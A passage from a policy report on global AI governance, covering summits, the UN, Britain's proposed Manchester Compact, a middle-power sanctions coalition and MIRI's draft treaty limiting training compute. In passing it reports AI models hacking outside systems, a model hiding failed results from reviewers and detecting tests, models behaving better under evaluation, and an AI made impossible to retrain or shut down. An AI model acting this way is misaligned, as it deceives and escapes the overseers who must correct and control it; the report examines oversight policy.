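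No American company can give orders to a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou, or send inspectors there. Nvidia has the most leverage, because Chinese developers want its chips, but it has lobbied to sell them more.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese developers have mostly made their safety promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance, which a government research institute helps to run. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, maintain safety teams and be more open about risks. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to stop at any threshold. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the nearest Chinese equivalent to the Seoul frameworks.

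Z.ai has gone further than most by signing both the Seoul commitments and the call for red lines. By contrast, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly described artificial superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal in September 2025. None of these documents commits a Chinese developer to slow down.

Chinese companies also have less freedom to make a separate deal with American ones. Since August 2023 they have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and they would probably need official approval to agree privately with foreign rivals to hold back a national priority. This government control could make a slowdown easier to carry out if Beijing wanted one, because it could order the companies to slow down. The companies themselves have a reason not to ask for a slowdown, because they trail their American rivals and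 an agreement that held everyone to the same pace would keep them behind.

### Should the industry police itself?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects to who would be in charge. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Even if the leading company is sincere, a slowdown it designs may also protect its lead.

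Amodei partly agrees in his reply, asking for legislation and outside evaluators. He also thinks good practice spreads without legislation, through what he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take an interest in it. The evidence for this is mainly his own account. OpenAI brought in embedded assessors two months after Anthropic promised to, but by then it had also signed the accord and had its own incidents to answer for, so Anthropic's example may not have been the reason.

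Karpf's objection is strongest against the White House Accord, which leaves enforcement to each company's board. According to a New York Times report that Basu summarizes, OpenAI executives brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same executives might also ignore another internal team that reports to them. Embedded evaluators are harder to ignore if they can publish what they find, and would be harder still to ignore if the law required companies to have them and a regulator could act on their reports.

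### Would a Western slowdown help China?

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China catches up. Amodei gives this as his reason for refusing to stop, but he argues that the United States can use part of its lead on safety and protect the rest with export controls. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy, although it is uncertain how much that would hold them back.

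Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months. If American companies reached some dangerous level of ability a year later than they otherwise would, and a Chinese developer seven months behind kept its own pace, the Chinese developer would get there five months before them. American companies could delay by a few months on their own without losing their lead, which is enough time to test one generation of models better. The longer delay Amodei hopes for would require either tighter export controls or a Chinese slowdown, and companies can't bring about either.

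## Have summits, the G20 and the United Nations produced binding rules?

Only governments can make a slowdown apply in both the United States and China. Since 2023 they have discussed AI at four dedicated summits, in the G20 group of large economies and at the United Nations, but these forums have produced only non-binding agreements, not a treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a smaller body, has negotiated an AI treaty to protect human rights, but the treaty exempts national security.

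| Forum | Members | Legal force | Subject | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Whoever the host invites | None | Safety at first, later investment and access | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Mainly European states, plus others that negotiated it | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to other members |
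| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | Evidence on non-military AI | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | None | Governance of non-military AI | None |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | None | Mainly growth and innovation | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | The G20 | Not specified | Human control, openness, outside checks, misuse | Not specified |

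### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It insisted on inviting China despite reported objections from other countries, according to BFPG's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States, China and 26 other countries promised little more than further research and meetings. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) had predicted that the summit would not deliver a regulatory framework but could be an important first step.

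In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries agreed to work out the point at which the risks of frontier AI become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended but did not sign. A shared threshold could have become the defined duty in a later treaty, but the Paris summit of February 2025 ended without one.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government wanted the declaration to address national security more fully. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that interest in significant regulation appeared to have declined.

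At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, almost 90 countries and international organizations, again including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation. That was about three times as many as had signed at Bletchley Park, but the declaration did not limit any AI system.

The summits have no permanent staff, and each host chooses the subject. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain lost control of the series once more governments began to care about AI. Those governments did not share Britain's focus on safety, and France dropped it.

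### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the European Union and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A year after opening for signature, it still had too few ratifications to take effect.

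The convention requires its members to make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights. Members must also address the risks from private companies, though each government can choose how. They must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but they don't have to impose one. They report to each other on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation, and the convention sets no penalties.

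Three exemptions make the convention nearly irrelevant to dangerous AI. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defense at all. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A developer could therefore train an extremely capable model, and a government could adapt it for its army, largely outside the convention.

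### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and write a yearly report that must be useful to policymakers but cannot recommend policies. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Governments do not negotiate a treaty at the Dialogue, and its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary.

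The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly can act by majority, so the United States could not block the panel, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, so the United States can ignore the panel's findings. The year's meetings did not bring the great powers closer, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them as moving further apart.

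### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has made the most ambitious current proposal. In September 2026 he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, citing its ties with the European Union, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency.

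Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They warned that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it is under way. A government that waits for proof could therefore already be running out of time to respond.

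*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the evidence in the letter. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 percent of runs it suspected it was being tested.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact:

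- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors".

The guardrail on human control is the most important and the hardest to turn into a rule. According to the institute's letter, nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. Governments would have to forbid today's frontier models if they applied the guardrail strictly, while a loose version would let any company claim to comply. A narrower duty, such as being able to shut down every running copy of a model within a set number of minutes, would be easier to check.

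Incident reporting is much closer to an enforceable rule. Burnham's announcement also covered his government's cybersecurity bill, which would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines for breaking the rules. The compact sets no reporting deadline, does not define an incident and imposes no fines.

Burnham has also not specified who would choose the experts for the independent checks, what they could see or whether a company could turn them away. The experts would examine developers, but no one would examine governments, so neither Washington nor Beijing could use the compact to find out whether the other was running a secret project. Testing is also limited because a model may behave better than usual when it detects signs that it is being tested. The announcement includes no penalties for companies or states that break their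 commitments.

These gaps may exist partly because the proposal is new. The institute is due to publish details of international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Britain would then negotiate through 2027 and host the leaders that November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham admitted the world could not wait that long to act. In September 2026, Amodei gave a timeline of 6 to 12 months for a dangerous swarm of AI agents, which would end before the November summit.

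Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet Office minister, has called for something stronger, a multinational treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports. Burnham's government is putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept guardrails that it has not yet made binding on its own companies.

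### What the G20 agreed three months earlier

Burnham's proposal goes to the G20, whose innovation ministers recently endorsed a very different approach. In Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026, they called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They warned that inflexible regulation can restrict innovation, and affirmed that consumers will determine through competition which AI models best meet their needs. Their statement supports "secure and trustworthy" AI but contains nothing about frontier AI, loss of control or outside inspection.

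Britain is a G20 member, so this was its position too. It could argue that the statement leaves room for "engagement in international discussions", and that the ministers were there to discuss growth. But the American hosts were also working against the kind of institution a strong compact would need. A White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*).

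That position could soften. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, found the administration divided over AI policy even as it asked other countries to follow its lead. For now, Britain cannot count on American support. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for Chatham House, judges that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails but needs support from the United States and China.

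### Why consensus produces weak texts

The G20 adopts a joint statement only if every member accepts it. Suppose 20 governments are choosing how strict an AI rule should be, from 0 (no rule) to 10, and each prefers the option closest to its own ideal. Nineteen want an 8 and one wants a 1. The reluctant government will veto anything above 2, because having no rule would be closer to what it wants. The other 19 must then choose between accepting a 2 and having no rule.

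Voting would not solve the problem. A majority could adopt a strong rule, but if the reluctant government controlled most of the world's AI compute and ignored the rule, it might achieve less than a weak rule that the government followed. Countries must often choose between a weak rule that covers the great powers and a strong one that doesn't.

Negotiators can also reach consensus by choosing words that each side understands differently. "Human control" might mean an emergency switch to one government and a person approving every important decision to another, so both can sign without changing anything. Consensus can fail when the wording is too specific to allow this. In the same week as the Chapel Hill meeting, China accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers, objecting to passages on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split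 with China on global trade* (2026) reports.

A reluctant member may accept more if the others offer it something, as richer countries did with poorer ones under the Montreal Protocol. Leicht doubts this would work with the United States, because it can already regulate most of the leading developers at home and needs little from other countries on AI. He adds that talks are slow while opinions about AI change quickly, so leaders may reopen a bargain their officials struck when AI seemed less important. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical product law and almost failed when AI became a major political issue.

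These are good reasons to expect little from the G20, although Leicht's essay appears to predate the AI diplomacy of late 2026. Leaders are now much more involved, which removes one of the obstacles he describes, but the veto remains. Britain could avoid it by going ahead with a smaller group. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could agree on stricter terms, but the great powers might not be in it.

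### Can soft law prepare the way for a treaty?

Defenders argue that summits and declarations let governments start the slow preparation for binding rules early. Before governments can enforce a rule, they need agreed definitions, tests that produce the same result in different countries, and organizations with trained staff. They can develop all of these without a treaty, then use them when a binding agreement becomes politically possible.

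Voluntary rules on other dangerous technologies have become binding. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on what countries should tell their neighbors about a radiation leak. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union at first kept quiet. Negotiators drew on the guidelines and had a binding convention on early notification ready by September. Rules on trade in hazardous chemicals took longer to become binding. Governments began a voluntary system in 1989 under which importing countries could refuse certain pesticides and industrial chemicals, and turned it into a treaty in 1998.

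Both treaties required governments to share information or respect another country's refusal, a much smaller concession than giving up a strategic technology. The nuclear case also suggests that prepared proposals may need a shock before they become law. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Leicht similarly advises keeping short, simple proposals ready for leaders to adopt in an emergency.

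With AI, the preparation has gone furthest on basic definitions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its nonbinding definition of an "AI system" in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both adopted very similar wording. That definition identifies what counts as AI, but governments have not agreed on what counts as dangerous AI, which the thresholds they discussed in Seoul would have settled.

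Testing has advanced too. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance", according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. By the Seoul summit, it had publicly released its testing software and published an international scientific report, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the company announced the model.

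The UK's AI Security Institute has real expertise but no power to compel anyone. Its access depends on companies and on the US government, which has blocked it before. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that the institute's guidance is nonbinding and that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about institutes in different countries using different tests. A treaty could not easily rely on such tests if a model could pass in one country and fail in another. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements, but hopes to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

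Soft law has already become binding within some countries. California's SB 53, for example, makes the kind of safety framework promised in Seoul a legal duty. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies the law to affect AI governance around the world. Countries have taken no comparable step with each other. Three years after the Bletchley Park summit, governments have more experts and better tests, but they have not agreed on a danger threshold and have no right to inspect each other.

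The standards that Britain has promised before the Miami summit could start to change that if they include measurable limits and a common way to test for them. Negotiators could then use the standards after a serious accident, or if Washington and Beijing decided to make a deal. If the standards only restate the four guardrails, governments would still have to agree on limits and tests when they had the least time to do so.

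## Could a coalition of middle powers bring the great powers in?

A coalition without the United States and China could agree on much stricter rules than the G20, where Britain is taking its Manchester Compact. The coalition would then have to make both countries follow rules they had no part in writing. The most developed plan for doing this is in a 2025 paper by two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI. Under this plan, middle powers would sign a binding treaty to prevent superintelligence and would cut trade with any country that kept working towards it, including the great powers.

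### Why middle powers might lose whoever wins

The plan rests on a forecast in a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. The race then ends in one of three ways: a great power becomes strong enough to dominate everyone else, people lose control of AI, or the power that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

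A middle power does badly in all three. Even if its ally won the race safely, the middle power could not resist anything the ally chose to do afterwards. The paper calls siding with a great power the "Vassal's Wager", because the middle power is betting that its ally will win, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect the middle power's sovereignty.

So far, though, Chinese developers have stayed months behind American ones instead of falling further back. The paper accepts that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) leaves open how fast AI will advance and how far the best systems will outperform cheap ones. It argues that control of an irreplaceable part of the supply chain is most valuable when progress is fast and the gap is large. If cheap models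 stay close to the frontier, a government that fears only dependence has less reason to risk a trade war, but one that fears losing control of AI still has a reason, because cheap models do not remove that danger.

### How the penalties would rise

Members would accept limits on their own AI development and let others check that they comply. Conjecture and ControlAI suggest borrowing articles for these rules from the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, while their own plan is mainly about getting other countries to accept the same rules.

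Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider carried on with dangerous research, the penalties would rise in steps:

1. tighter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

In extreme cases, members could also claim a right to use force in self-defense. The treaty would classify the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, but many governments would dispute that reading of the law.

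The treaty would set in advance the penalty for crossing each red line, and all members would impose it together. Outsiders would then know what to expect, and no member would have to confront a great power alone.

If the coalition set its first red line at Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, both great powers would be in breach on the first day, and members would have to punish them immediately or lose credibility. A higher limit would give the great powers time to comply, but their models would keep improving in the meantime.

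### Would enough countries qualify?

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to take part without paying for sanctions too weak to work. The authors think a coalition of this size could form without a great power and put real pressure on one.

World Bank figures for 2024 show that money is the easier condition to meet. The table counts the European Union as a single member.

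| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17% | 6% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six and India | 33% | 27% | Yes |
| The same six and Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 33% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |

The six rich members produce about $33 trillion of the world's $111 trillion, well above the requirement. But they have only about 764 million people, and the treaty requires about 1.63 billion. India alone could make up the difference. Without India or a great power, the six would need at least four more countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. These countries have less money to lose in a trade war with the United States, but they have less to spare, and many want more access to AI. They would probably ask for something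 in return for joining, as developing countries did under the Montreal Protocol.

The entry-into-force rule is also based on members' size rather than their leverage. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force by themselves. They would control Dutch lithography machines, but not Taiwan's chip factories or South Korea's memory chip production. A condition closer to the Montreal Protocol's would require the ratifying countries to account for a certain share of the world's chipmaking.

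Even the EU might struggle to act on time. Its 27 governments must approve sanctions unanimously, so any one of them could block a penalty that the treaty was supposed to make automatic.

### What could the coalition withhold?

The coalition's best asset would be the chip supply chain. The United States could not quickly replace Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories or Korean memory. An embargo would slow American developers, since their computing power would grow much more slowly, but they could keep using existing data centers. The effects could come sooner if ASML, which makes the lithography machines, also withdrew the engineers who maintain them in American factories.

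Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the United States does not control the most important source of leverage in the contest over chips. Yet the Netherlands has lost billions of dollars in sales to China by following American export policy, which suggests that Washington had more leverage than the Dutch.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials. They had negotiated from 2022 to 2024 over sales to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation behind its best. The interviews indicated that without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted sales when they did.

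The Dutch appeared at first to have won a concession, because ASML could keep shipping machines for months after the new controls began. China's share of ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023. Washington objected when it noticed, and the Dutch government withdrew some of the licenses in January 2024. The United States had also claimed authority over some Dutch machines because they contained American technology. It could have used a broader version of this power from the start, an option one official called a "pistol on the table". Former officials gave several reasons for waiting, above all the value of alliances, but none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

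ASML depends on the United States too. The light source for its most advanced machines comes from California, and ASML makes the machines under an American license. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if three conditions hold: the great power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls, the great power would lose more from a cutoff, and the middle power could survive the retaliation for long enough. On its own, the Netherlands meets only the first.

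A coalition would have a better chance of meeting the other two, because its members could raise the cost to the United States and help each other withstand retaliation. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence against one country acting alone than against a large group acting together. But the officials had served under President Biden, who wanted to repair alliances. A president who cared less about alliances might retaliate sooner and harder.

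Members could also close their markets to unsafe AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the European market has changed the behavior of large American technology companies before. A company might accept an audit to keep its European customers, but it would be much less likely to give up superintelligence for them if it expected superintelligence to be worth more than all its current business.

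### What could the great powers withhold?

The countries with the most useful assets also have some of the most to lose.

| Possible member | What it could withhold | What it would put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | American parts for those machines; protection through NATO |
| Taiwan | Advanced chip manufacturing | American arms and support against China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | American troops and nuclear protection; trade with China |
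| Japan | Chipmaking materials and equipment | American troops and nuclear protection; trade with China |
| European Union | A large, rich market | American models and cloud services; protection through NATO |

Taiwan would be in the hardest position because it would have to impose sanctions on the United States, which it relies on for weapons, while China claims its territory. South Korea and Japan would face a milder version of the same problem, and North Korea also threatens them.

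In June 2026, governments saw how quickly they could lose access to AI. Anthropic had announced that it would let institutions in fifteen partner countries use Mythos, then its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The government also temporarily restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

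The June cutoff did little lasting damage, but a similar one would be more serious once hospitals, power grids and armies depended on frontier AI. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. A coalition that hopes to use its leverage therefore has a reason to act early.

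The United States could retaliate even if the coalition imposed no sanctions. Brookings recommends a much milder partnership, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would build some of their own industrial AI, but says Washington could still respond with conditions on advanced chip sales, stricter terms for cloud services, tariffs or pressure through security ties. Japan's Noetra project, which aims to develop Japanese AI for robots, would be vulnerable to chip restrictions because its planned computing cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

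China can apply pressure too. It has repeatedly restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In 2020 it imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Each great power could use such measures against one coalition member at a time.

### Would the members stay together?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the plan's honesty about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, but calls it an "outright impossible sell" with "no off-ramps" and "great rewards for defection". Suppose American retaliation would cost a ten-member coalition $100 billion, or $10 billion each if shared equally. But the United States decides where the damage falls, so it could impose all of it on one member and offer to stop if that member left.

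One of the plan's authors conceded in an online discussion that the first version did not deal with this tactic, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. This threat may not be credible by Barrett's test, because the remaining members would lose more trade by punishing a defector and would push it closer to the United States. Compensating members under attack might work better, though someone would have to pay for it.

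The author also argued that members would need to believe deeply in the danger. A bribe is unlikely to tempt a government that expects even a successful American superintelligence to end its independence. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the plan depend on a conviction that few governments have expressed. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty left when they felt directly threatened, and a coalition on AI would expose its own members to threats by provoking the great powers.

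Sanctions might also fail if American or Chinese leaders expected superintelligence within a few years, because they might accept enormous losses for a chance to dominate the world. The authors agree that even complete economic isolation might not stop them, but argue that sanctions could still slow the great powers' programs and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. The plan would then depend less on trade, where middle powers have some strength, and more on force, where most of them are far weaker than either great power.

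The authors hope that the pressure will eventually make the great powers race to join the coalition instead of racing to build AI. Once the coalition was large enough, each great power could badly weaken the other by joining, and neither would want to be the last outside. China would have more reason to join first, because a halt would stop the American lead from growing. China and the six rich members in the table would together have about 46 percent of the world's GDP. But those six would then be helping Beijing put economic pressure on Washington, which any American ally would find hard to justify at home.

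### Help the United States instead?

In an essay for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson starts from almost the same fear but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, leaving middle powers far behind. He thinks these countries should help the United States beat China and insist in return on access to frontier AI for their companies and armies.

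Davidson suggests several ways middle powers could make cutting them off harmful to the United States. They could host American companies' data centers, buy large stakes in those companies, adopt AI widely and support American foreign policy. They would also need a credible alternative, which he thinks can only be China. If the United States denied them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand the ability to disable American data centers if the United States broke its promise.

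If that failed, Davidson would have them ask the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to help it attack or dominate other countries. He acknowledges that to make this promise binding, Americans would have to give the AI so much power that they could never retrain it, replace it or switch it off. Inspectors would also have to work out whether people could ever overcome the AI, which is much harder than checking how it was trained.

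Chatham House describes a simpler option, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This is close to the Vassal's Wager. The guarantee matters because an ally that has given up its alternatives has little to bargain with if it loses access. In the June 2026 cutoff, partner countries lost access less than two weeks after Anthropic had announced it.

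Siding with the United States is easier than sanctioning it, because it builds on existing alliances and each country can begin alone. But siding with it is less useful for limiting dangerous AI. The middle powers Davidson describes would bargain mainly for access, and their help would strengthen the American program. He suggests they could press for a pause if they saw the United States heading for total dominance, but he expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

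Other proposals fall between these two. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends a joint frontier AI project among "bridge powers", citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The project would make these countries less dependent but add another developer to the race. Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to steer American development and work on defenses against misuse instead. He admits that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but thinks using it to halt AI would ruin their economies.

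### What governments did in 2026

No government has adopted the coalition plan. The closest step came on 21 September 2026, when Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India were not among them.

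In the call, the 20 countries ask companies to accept mandatory testing, with independent evaluators, before they deploy their models. They also ask UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A meeting is a much weaker response than an embargo, and the call includes no penalties. If the 20 countries had signed the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty instead, the treaty would not have taken effect, because they have only about 15 percent of the world's GDP and 6 percent of its people. The day after the call, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

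In November, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration in Paris with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common way to evaluate frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. These tests could help a later treaty define its red lines. The companies' support shows how far the declaration is from the coalition plan, which would stop much of their work.

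Tapscott (2026) reports in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* that Canadian foreign-policy experts want a broader alliance and urged Canada and the EU to draft a "Middle Power Charter" on independence and shared technology.

Many of the same countries were also moving closer to Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, in late June, after Japan and South Korea. According to Brookings, the State Department drafted a letter warning members that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

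An earlier middle-power initiative, on the responsible military use of AI, has lost great-power support. The United States and China both endorsed its first statement in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second in 2024. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that neither endorsed the third and that the number of supporters had fallen from more than 60 to 40. RSIS thinks the forum can still be useful without them.

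## What would a treaty led by the United States and China contain?

A coalition of middle powers would have to push the United States and China into a treaty. If the two countries wanted one themselves, they could start from the full draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published for them in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The draft would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using the AI they already have.

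### What the MIRI draft forbids

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also includes a presumption that any unauthorized development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector would therefore only have to show that a developer had crossed a limit, without proving intent.

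The draft requires approval for training new models with more than 10²² FLOP and bans training them with more than 10²⁴. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty.

The limit on retraining is tighter because many older models are already powerful. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not recall copies already downloaded, but it could limit how much people improve them.

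To get approval, a developer would show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and use only training methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The technical body could halt a training run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt systems with a safe, narrow purpose, such as self-driving cars or medical tools, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

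The draft also controls chips to make secret training harder. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a cluster just below the limit would be slow. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. The two governments could also cap yearly production to keep any country from stockpiling chips for a breakout.

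Limits on compute would become less effective if AI research continued, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They cite as precedent the American rule that information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech, and a ban on AI papers could face the same challenge.

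### One laboratory under the rules

Suppose a company in Oregon has 20,000 H100s and a popular chatbot, which it trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the treaty. The company could go on selling the chatbot after registering its data center and accepting monitors, but it could not train a successor with that much computation. Training the chatbot took about ten weeks on these chips, at 40 percent of their peak speed. At that speed, a new training run would reach the treaty's limit in a day and a half.

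The company can still update the chatbot. A training run of up to about 20 minutes stays below 10²² FLOP and needs no approval. A longer run needs the consent of both inspectors, and after three and a half hours it would reach the absolute limit for older models.

The rules would be looser for specialized models. The company could train a small model to read X-rays, using 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, without approval. A drug-design model trained with ten times as much compute would need approval. If a medical model needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the company could ask for an exemption, which either Washington or Beijing could veto.

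If one of its engineers discovered a way to train general-purpose models with half the compute, the company would have to report the discovery to a national agency, which would keep it from spreading. A better way to prompt the old chatbot would be harder to classify. The article on research refers to training methods, and prompting does not train anything, but according to the commentary, the aim is also to stop advances in the algorithms that run finished models.

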